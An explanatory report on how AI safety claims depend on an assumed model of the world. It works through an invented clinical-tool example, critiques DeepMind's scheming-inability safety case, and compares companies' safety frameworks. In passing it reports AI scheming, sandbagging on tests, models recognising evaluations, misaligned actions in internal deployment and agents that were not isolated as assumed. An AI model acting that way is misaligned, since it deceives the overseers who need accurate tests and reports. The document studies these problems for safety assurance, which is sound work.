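# Stating AI safety claims when the world model may be wrong

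## What a safety claim assumes about the world

A safety claim about an AI system states that harm from the system will stay below a given limit, in a given use and over a given period. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and hospitals and banks rely on them when deciding whether to use one. Many published claims are less specific. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and also gives a numerical version, in which the probability of harm above a given financial loss or number of deaths is no more than a given percentage. Readers can work out what would make the numerical version false, which is hard to do when a claim only says "unacceptable".

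A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, behind a claim that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965; work on safety cases for the most capable AI models began to grow quickly around 2024. They quote an older definition, in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Whoever writes a safety case therefore has to describe that environment, and the description may be wrong.

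In this report, "world model" means the description of the world on which a safety claim depends. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it as a mathematical description of how an AI system affects the outside world, and they want developers to prove guarantees relative to it. Much current AI research instead uses the phrase for an internal representation with which a system interprets its surroundings and predicts what comes next. Zou (2026) surveys world models of this kind in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A self-driving car may have an excellent world model in this second sense while its manufacturer's safety claim rests on a poor account of how other drivers behave.

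Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be false. Some developers never write down their world model, but they still have one, and writing it down makes those beliefs explicit.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the world model and the parts of the world that matter to the claim. The definition is limited to those parts because every model leaves things out. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the statistician George Box, who said that since all models are wrong, the scientist should look for what is importantly wrong and not worry about mice when there are tigers about.

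### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are there for easy arithmetic. An AI tool gives advice to clinicians in N = 1,000,000 consultations a year. It makes a serious error at a rate p, which its operator estimates at 2 in 100,000. Clinicians read the advice before acting on it and catch most of the errors, but they miss a share m, estimated at 0.1. The expected number of uncaught serious errors in a year is then

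N × p × m = 1,000,000 × 0.00002 × 0.1 = 2.

The operator's safety claim is that uncaught serious errors will stay below 10 a year. The expected number is 2. If the errors occur independently, the chance of 10 or more in any one year is roughly 1 in 20,000.

This looks comfortable. The world model behind it assumes that next year's consultations will resemble the ones that produced the estimate of p, that p and m can change independently, and that nothing else about the tool lets serious errors through.

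### Wrong numbers

Nuclear engineers already classify this kind of uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) covers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how likely a plant is to suffer various accidents. The guidance separates uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness. The corresponding mistakes are parameter error, structural error and scope error.

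A parameter error is a wrong number in a model that has the right form. Suppose the tool errs in 1 of 100,000 routine cases and 11 of 100,000 complicated ones, and a tenth of the test cases were complicated. The average is 2 in 100,000, as estimated. Then clinics with older and sicker patients start using the tool, and half the cases are complicated. Now p is 6 in 100,000 and the expected total is 6 a year. The tool has not changed, and the claim still holds, but with a smaller margin.

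The estimate of m is more doubtful. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors handled 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it in about 56% of cases, after statistical adjustment. With m = 0.56, the expected total in the example is 11, which is over the limit. But the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, and doctors who never saw the suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis about 39% of the time. The difference between 56% and 39% is too small to be conclusive in a study of this size.

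The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Neither experiment measures m for a real tool in ordinary use. Still, m = 0.1 is an optimistic guess, and the claim fails once m reaches 0.5.

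### Wrong relations

A structural error is a wrong relation between the model's quantities. In the example, the assumption that p and m are independent may be such an error. A clinician with 5,000 consultations a year meets a serious error from this tool about once in ten years. If p were halved, that would fall to about once in twenty years, which would probably affect how carefully the clinician reads, and therefore m.

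Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what a sensible reviewer would do. A reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an error, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. So the share missed, m, is e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to repair if caught and c minutes later on if missed. The part of the expected cost that depends on V is

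V + p × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R),

and it is lowest where p × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R). The left side is p × m, the rate at which errors get through. The right side does not contain p. As long as checking is worth anyone's time, then, a better tool lets through exactly as many errors as a worse one, because the reviewer spends less effort on it.

Lijo's result, applied to the invented tool, would keep p × m at 2 in 1,000,000. Halving p to 1 in 100,000 would double m to 0.2, and the yearly total would stay at 2. This assumes the clinician knows the true error rate. A clinician who believes the tool errs once in 500,000 consultations, when it really errs once in 100,000, has no reason to check at all, so m is 1.

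| Case | p | m | Expected uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | 2 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Tool improves, checking unchanged | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tool improves, checking falls in proportion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Tool improves, checking stops | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 |

In the last row, the tool is twice as good as before, but the expected total has risen fivefold to 10, which is the limit. At that expected total, more than half of all years would reach the limit.

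The best evidence for the last row, where effort falls as quality rises, comes from recruitment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, gave some of them AI recommendations, and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. This effect is stronger than Lijo's calibrated reviewer would show. Interviews also support the last row. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This evidence makes a fixed m hard to defend, though it doesn't show that clinicians would stop checking altogether.

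Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a driving example. An autonomous vehicle covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and the developer infers a failure rate below one in a million miles. Then human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The inference was sound for traffic as it was during the test, but deployment changed how people drove. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will happen, since using powerful AI itself creates new situations.

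Even N can change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency whose screening tools halve its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the clinical example, the same changes to p and N would raise the expected total from 2 to 3 if m stayed constant.

As the NRC concedes, the line between parameter and structural error is not sharp, because a small change in a model's form can look just like a change in one of its numbers. In practice, a better estimate fixes a parameter error but not a structural one, where the operator can measure m correctly in January and still be wrong by December.

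### Missing causes

A scope error occurs when the model leaves out something that can cause the harm. N × p × m covers only errors that occur one at a time. Suppose instead that a software update gives the tool a wrong dose for a common drug, causing a serious error in 1 consultation in 100, and nobody notices for a week. With about 19,000 consultations a week, that makes about 190 errors, and clinicians would miss about 19 of them even with m at 0.1.

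This is hard to see in the yearly average. If the chance of such an update in any year is 1 in 10, the expected total rises only from 2 to about 4, still below the limit of 10. But the chance of exceeding the limit in a given year rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 10.

According to Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a risk model covers only the accident causes its builders know about, and for a new system those can be a small fraction of the total, so the risk estimate is systematically too low. For a gap that analysts know about, the NRC accepts a bounding calculation showing that even a pessimistic figure for the missing cause would not matter much. Analysts cannot do this for gaps they are unaware of, so the NRC relies on safety margins and similar measures for those.

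### Deep uncertainty

Two people at the operator could disagree in good faith about whether m is fixed or rises as the tool improves, and neither could put a defensible probability on a faulty update. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for the field, adds that such decisions often unfold over time in interaction with the system, which fits the clinicians' slackening attention. One response is robust decision making, which tests a plan across many possible futures without first settling their probabilities.

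Decision theory distinguishes this from two milder kinds of doubt, as Formenti (2026) explains in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Under risk, there is a single model and only the outcome is uncertain. For example, the expected total is 2, but a given year may bring none or five. Under ambiguity, the right model belongs to a known set, but we don't know which member it is, as when p lies somewhere between 1 and 6 in 100,000. Under misspecification, the right model is outside the set. However far an operator widens the range for p, the set will still not include a world in which m depends on p.

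### Why more of the same testing does not help

More testing can resolve doubts about parameter error, but it takes many cases. Lijo gives the standard rule that certifying an error rate of q with 95% confidence takes about 3/q audited cases without a failure, which is 150,000 cases for a rate of 2 in 100,000. With enough cases and the right mix of patients, the operator can estimate p accurately.

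The same cases contain hardly any information about m. The tool errs about twice in 100,000 trial consultations, which gives about two chances to see whether a clinician notices. Researchers get round this by planting errors, and Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. But if vigilance depends on how often the tool errs, a reader who meets an error in every third or fourth case will behave differently from one who meets an error once in 50,000 cases. Planting errors would then change m, and a larger trial of the same design would only measure the changed value more precisely.

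Testing is even less useful against the faulty update, because a million consultations with one version of the tool include no updates. The relevant sample size is the number of updates. After 12 monthly updates without a fault, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a fault in each update is below about 22%.

Records from actual use can mislead too. At the base estimates, the tool makes 20 serious errors a year, of which clinicians catch 18. After the tool improves and clinicians stop checking, it makes 10 errors and they catch none. An operator that counts the errors clinicians report would see the count drop from 18 to 0 and conclude that the tool had become nearly perfect. Formenti studies games with this feature, where players settle into beliefs that feedback from their own play cannot falsify. To find the structural error, the operator would have to audit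 consultations in which no clinician reported a problem, or compare clinicians who use tools of different quality.

### Writing the doubt down

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For the clinical tool, one defeater would be "unless clinicians check less as the tool improves", and another would be "unless a single update repeats the same mistake everywhere".

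*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, then requires the developer to resolve the doubt, or "defeater", either by showing on closer analysis that it is unfounded or by changing the system or the case. The operator could send each update to 1% of consultations for its first week. If somebody spots the fault before the wider release, the faulty update would cause about 2 serious errors that week instead of 190, and on average 0.2 errors would get past the clinicians. The doubt about the clinicians' checking is harder to remove, because the operator does not control how closely a tired clinician reads.

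All of this depends on someone thinking of the doubt. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument.

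## How published AI safety arguments treat their assumptions

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that lays out its reasoning in unusual detail. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues) argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers criticized the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, April 2026). Much of their criticism concerns the world around the model rather than the model itself.

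### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind claimed that Gemini "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its objectives differed from those its developers intended. DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini has the intended objectives, which would be harder.

The argument has two branches. One is about the world: to cause severe harm (H), a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth (S), the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness (A), which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. The other is about the model: Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. So the argument runs

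- H requires both S and A
- Gemini lacks S or lacks A
- therefore Gemini cannot bring about H.

The inference is valid, so the argument is sound if its two premises are true. DeepMind's tests provide evidence only about the second. Gemini did poorly on tasks meant to measure stealth and situational awareness, but even failing all of them would not have made the first premise more likely. The first premise contains the world model on which the claim depends, which covers how severe harm comes about at a company like Google and how well the company monitors its systems.

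DeepMind supported this premise by citing other researchers' publications and comparing AI with employees. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it.

### How the review worked

The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. It breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and allows only a few kinds of argument step. A writer can split a claim into parts, give a vague term an exact meaning, or substitute a claim about one thing for a claim about something similar. Each step needs a side-claim that justifies it.

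Substitutions are a good place to look for hidden assumptions. In the invented clinical example, the operator might substitute "clinicians caught 90% of serious errors in a trial" for "clinicians will catch 90% of serious errors next year". This requires the side-claim that clinicians read as carefully in ordinary work as in a trial, which is easy to doubt once someone writes it down.

An Assurance 2.0 assessment checks whether the argument is coherent, searches for defeaters, and then identifies what doubt remains and whether anyone has accepted the risk. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. This is a high standard. A co-author of the method helped apply it, which matters when interpreting the results.

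The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the optimism of people assessing their own work. They read the case separately before discussing it, and drew up their own list of ways Gemini could contribute to severe harm. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what its main claim meant before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end.

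### What the safety case leaves undefined

DeepMind's safety case does not define severe harm. In a separate paper, the company described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers couldn't check a claim without a threshold, so they chose their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They took it from a New York AI law and a British government scale for rating risks.

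DeepMind also limited its claim to "internal deployment" without saying which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. The term could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. These two readings require very different amounts of evidence. In car safety engineering, the rigour a system needs depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and how well someone can control it when something goes wrong. If Gemini were writing code for Android, the exposure would be very high.

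DeepMind's paper also lacks a system model, a description of the parts of the deployed system and how they work together. The reviewers drew their own, with 11 components, including the language model, the people who set tasks and review the results, the software that supplies context and memory, the tools the model can use, and the access rules, monitors and logs around it. DeepMind tested only the language model, but its claim is about what happens in deployment, where all 11 components are present.

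One route to harm that the reviewers describe doesn't require a misaligned model. A team gives an AI some low-risk work, the results are good, and people start to check less. Eventually the AI writes most of the code, and nobody understands it well enough to notice a fault. As in the clinical example, m, the share of errors that people miss, rises because the tool has done well. DeepMind's comparison with employees doesn't account for oversight that weakens this way.

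### Does severe harm require stealth?

DeepMind's first premise depends on the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm" unless they are exceptionally stealthy. DeepMind labelled the supporting evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees, which they called an intuitive analogy. In their view, the publications DeepMind cited on situational awareness support the idea that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, which is a much weaker claim than that severe harm requires it.

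The reviewers then looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and the reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the damage came from ordinary changes that reached powerful systems when the usual controls failed, and nobody was hiding anything.

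Knight Capital is a poor counter-example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold, although the estimate is rough because the headline the reviewers cite gives a UK cost of *up to* £2.3 billion.

Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's premise is about deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could therefore reply, with some force, that CrowdStrike only shows that people under oversight can cause severe harm by mistake, which nobody doubted. The incidents still count against the premise as worded, because if normal controls can let a disastrous change through by accident, it's hard to see why only a top human-level schemer could get one through on purpose.

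The main problem is the word "cannot", because a single counter-example refutes the claim. If DeepMind had instead said that default oversight lets through a severely harmful change less than once in so many million changes, two incidents 12 years apart would not refute it. But DeepMind would need data on how often controls fail, and would have to consider whether the rate for human work carries over to AI. The reviewers doubt that it does. AI systems work faster than people and can produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

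### What the case does well

The reviewers also found DeepMind's main claim clear, its tests thoughtful and its structure easy to follow, and they praised the company for releasing the tests publicly. DeepMind had itself listed some defeaters, which most developers don't do. The reviewers regard the gaps as typical of the field, and they could find them only because DeepMind had published enough to criticise.

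DeepMind's purpose for the case is also unclear. The published information about Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers applied the standard for a real deployment decision. If DeepMind meant the case as research, the missing hazard analysis and risk targets are a much smaller failing, but the first premise would still lack support.

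### Sorting the assumptions

Two of the reviewers returned to the case in August 2026 to ask whether a customer could reuse it (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*). The paper's example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its code.

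DeepMind's claim did not work for RobotCorp, because it relies on DeepMind's own oversight, and a customer gets the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues therefore argued that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a control case, one that depends on safeguards around the model. The harm threshold was also wrong for RobotCorp, since a company that sells robots cannot disregard all harm below $1 billion.

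They then sorted the assumptions. Some false statements are worth keeping in a safety case, and they call these "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for deliberate simplifications that are true enough for the purpose and make the situation easier to understand. A "useful assumption" is one that people accept so they can continue reasoning, whether or not it turns out to be true. An assumption that the argument needs but nobody has supported becomes a defeater.

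The clinical example contains all three kinds of assumption. The assumption that every clinician has the same m of 0.1 is false, but it doesn't affect the expected total as long as 0.1 is the right average over consultations and careless clinicians don't get more than their share of the tool's errors. The figure of a million consultations next year is a useful assumption, which the operator can correct during the year. The assumption that m stays constant when the tool improves is a defeater, for the reasons already given.

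In DeepMind's case Barrett and colleagues found four candidates for felicitous falsehoods:

- human stealth can stand in for AI stealth
- oversight works as well on AI as it does on people
- situational awareness consists of exactly three parts: knowing facts about language models and how people use and oversee them, applying those facts to one's own situation, and seeking out more
- a model without stealth and situational awareness has no other means of causing unacceptable harm.

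None of the assumptions passed. Three became defeaters, and the new case for RobotCorp replaced the assumption about oversight with specific controls, such as independent code checks and physical limits on what the robots can do.

RobotCorp's own claim is much more exact than DeepMind's. The probability that the coding agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months is to be less than 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products. The claim names the model version, the surrounding software and the agent's permissions. It also divides the risk:

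1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (scheming) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) = 1/10,000.

The sum is an upper limit only if every way of causing harm falls under at least one heading. A scope error occurs when the headings leave one out. The sum is still 1 in 10,000, but the claim may be false.

But a claim can be worded precisely without much evidence behind it. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything. Most of the evidence for the controls does not exist yet. Of the 18 defeaters they list, they mark only one as superseded and leave the others open or unresolved. They eventually changed the question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more work on the controls.

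Their most practical suggestion is borrowed from suppliers of railway and automotive components, who state the conditions the customer has to meet for their safety claims to hold. If an AI developer did the same, the operator of the clinical tool would learn, for example, that the supplier's error rate assumes a certain mix of patients.

### How far company policies state their assumptions

Developers rarely do this, according to a broader comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are the policies explaining how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked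 it for consistency.

One criterion is whether a company outlines the assumptions behind its safeguards against loss of control, such as the assumption that a model is not deliberately underperforming in tests. Another is whether it tracks how changes in the outside world affect risk, for instance whether misuse now takes fewer resources.

| Company | Overall score | States essential assumptions | Tracks outside changes |
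|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 10% |

DeepMind ranks fifth overall but first on both questions about assumptions. It earned its 50% for stating assumptions mainly by acknowledging that its safeguards depend on some, without setting them out for each safeguard. The overall scores hardly reflect these results, because stating assumptions counts for only 0.75% of the total when the weights are multiplied out.

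The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present and did not judge their quality. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The criticism in this section comes from a small group of people. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI worked on both the scoring and the review of DeepMind's case, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

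The frameworks show how companies word their claims. OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The CrowdStrike loss that the reviewers cited against DeepMind would be about a hundredth of that economic threshold, so whether it counts as a counter-example depends on whose definition one uses.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a standard for one level of safeguards: attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" should be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Whether safeguards meet this standard depends on what access and resources attackers can realistically get, which changes over time. Anthropic also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection,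 because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reasoning relies on an assumption about competitors. The increase may be small for each company in turn while the total risk keeps growing, though Anthropic did say that it would acknowledge the overall level of risk if it lowered its safeguards.

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk that its models will commit sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The reviewers of DeepMind's case call METR's work the closest precedent for their own, though unlike METR, they had only limited contact with the developer.

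OpenAI is at an earlier stage with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and nuclear plants don't have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Readers can at least tell from this that internal use is only partly in scope.

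OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate defences for research, internal use and public release. During research, the main assumption is that the model stays inside its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. This directly tests an assumption about the environment, which is rare in the published arguments, but it can only reveal weaknesses that those models find and report.

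### Do test results carry over to deployment?

Nearly all of these arguments assume that a model will behave in deployment much as it did in tests. DeepMind's claim relies on a slightly different assumption, that an ability Gemini did not show in tests will also be missing in deployment.

The reviewers asked whether the tasks measure the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result carries over to deployment. They judged the evidence by how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. On that basis, the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

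The same trial result can be good evidence for one claim about the clinical tool and useless for another. Suppose the tool makes two serious errors in a trial of 100,000 consultations. If its true rate of serious errors on the trial's mix of patients is 2 in 100,000, the chance of exactly two errors is about 27%. If the rate is 6 in 100,000, the chance is about 4.5%. So the result favours the lower rate by about six to one.

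Now suppose the operator wants to know the tool's error rate in clinics with older and sicker patients, which might be 2 or 6 in 100,000. The trial had few such patients. If the tool's rate on the trial's own mix of patients is 2 in 100,000 either way, the trial's two errors are equally likely under both answers, so the ratio is one to one. A trial ten times as large, with 20 errors, would raise the first ratio to about 70 million to one but leave the second at one to one.

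The reviewers did not put numbers like these on DeepMind's evidence, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlap, but they gave specific reasons to doubt it. The tests covered the bare model, while a deployed model may have tools, memory and information about its surroundings that make it more capable. DeepMind also did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model with enough situational awareness might recognise a test and change its behaviour, and then poor results on the other tests would mean very little. Barrett and colleagues add that the human results used for comparison were noisy, and that the comparison was reversed on two of the five tasks.

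The tests therefore could not settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had the abilities DeepMind said it lacked. The problem is worse for newer models, because the argument relies on models being unable to plan and understand their situation, and developers want models that can do both. Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

Some evidence also comes from real use. OpenAI reports that one of its models took misaligned actions during internal deployment. The company later replayed a small set of those situations with new monitoring. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Replaying real situations narrows the gap between test and deployment because nobody has to guess what deployment looks like. But the sample contains only problems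 that somebody had already noticed, so OpenAI can't use it to estimate how many it is missing.

Tests also rely on assumptions about the environment they run in. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had assumed were isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation turned out not to be, as the company acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

### Claims and their assumptions compared

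| Claim as worded | Assumption about the environment | Stated? | Tested or bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: Gemini "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" | Oversight that works on employees works as well on AI | Yes, as a premise | Neither; DeepMind argues by analogy |
| DeepMind: Gemini lacks the stealth or the situational awareness it would need | Tools, memory and context in deployment do not supply what the model lacks | No; the paper has no system model | Tests cover 1 of the reviewers' 11 components |
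| Anthropic, 2025 policy: attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain dangerous help | Attackers have only "realistic" access and resources | Yes, without numbers | Anthropic commits to stress-testing; no proof in advance that the safeguards suffice |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy: the added risk "would be small" | Another developer reaches dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards | Yes, as a condition | The condition limits Anthropic's share of the risk, not the total |
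| OpenAI: sandboxes contain models during research | The isolation holds | Yes | Tested continually by OpenAI's strongest models |
| RobotCorp (fictional): less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in three months | The listed routes to harm are complete and the controls work | Yes | Bounded on paper; most of the evidence is still to come |
| Clinical tool (invented): fewer than 10 uncaught serious errors a year | Clinicians check as carefully when the tool improves | Not in the original claim | Neither |

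## Guarantees that hold relative to one world model

The safety cases in the previous section rely on tests, analogies and expert judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues think the most powerful AI systems need something stricter, a quantitative guarantee that other people can check. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. They argue that tests alone cannot give AI the same assurance. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

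### What the verifier proves

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Some specifications need no world model. A verifier could show that the clinical tool never recommends more than a fixed maximum dose by examining the software alone. But the operator claims that fewer than 10 serious errors a year will get past clinicians, and that depends on what clinicians do with the advice. A guarantee of this claim has the form

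if the world model M is correct, the chance that the system violates the specification is at most δ.

The verifier proves that the system is safe if the world model M is accurate, but it does not prove that M is accurate. Every such guarantee is therefore a conditional claim, meaning a safety claim that holds only if a named model or assumption holds.

The operator's figure of 1 in 20,000 for the chance of reaching the limit is a guarantee of this kind, where M consists of the formula N × p × m and the assumption that errors are independent. The arithmetic is right, and a computer could check it, but it would still be right in a year when clinicians stopped reading the advice closely and 20 errors got through.

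Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and automated attempts to provoke failures are in the middle. At level 9 the verifier gives a mathematically sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read. They want level 8 or higher. Even a level 10 proof that the probability of failure is zero only shows that it is zero according to the world model M.

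### Six levels of world model

They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. The right-hand column applies their levels to the invented example.

| Level | World model | In the clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | The operator tests the tool and never describes the clinicians |
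| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts what clinicians will do, and nobody can inspect its reasons |
| 2 | A learned model that generates cause-and-effect models, which people test against known human-made ones | The operator checks that the learned model gives enough weight to Lijo's account of how reviewers behave |
| 3 | One or more cause-and-effect models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | N × p × m, after experts have examined every term and relation |
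| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Someone derives the clinicians' behaviour from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The software never recommends more than the maximum dose |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 uses a world model. Level 0 relies on assumptions that nobody has written down, while the claim at level 5 is so limited that it doesn't need any.

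Level 1 is the easiest to reach with current methods, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes this problem in safety filters, which block actions they predict will be dangerous. Errors in the learned model can make a filter too cautious, or overconfident in unsafe situations. One proposed remedy is to infer a probability distribution over many models instead of relying on one.

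Different parts of a single system can be modelled at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers might model sensors at level 5, but cannot be that rigorous about social phenomena. The operator of the clinical tool could prove much about the software, but would find it hard to reach even level 3 when modelling the clinicians.

### Allowing for more than will happen

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a model of people to be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing each person's possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. This is a form of conservative over-approximation, in which the model allows everything that can happen in the real world and usually some things that can't. If the system is safe under everything the model allows, it is safe in the real world.

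For the clinical tool, the operator could replace m = 0.1 with a range and check the worst case.

| Share of errors clinicians may miss | Highest expected total a year | Chance of 10 or more in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | 2 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Anything up to 0.2 | 4 | About 1 in 120 |
| Anything up to 0.5 | 10 | About 54% |
| Anything up to 1 | 20 | More than 99% |

The last range must contain the true value of m, because the fraction of errors missed is always between 0 and 1. This is true however m depends on p, so the range also covers the structural error from the first section, and the operator doesn't need to know how the two are related.

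But the tool fails the check. To bring the expected total back to 2 with m = 1, the operator would need a tool with one tenth as many serious errors, 2 in 1,000,000 instead of 2 in 100,000. Claiming that error rate would be much stronger, because it would hold whether or not anyone checked the advice. The operator could also choose a narrower range for m, say up to 0.2, but would then need evidence that clinicians never get worse than that.

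Over-approximation helps less with scope errors. Giving m a range does not account for the faulty update that raises p to 1 in 100 for a week. The model covers that update only if someone thinks to let p vary too.

### A bound on model error

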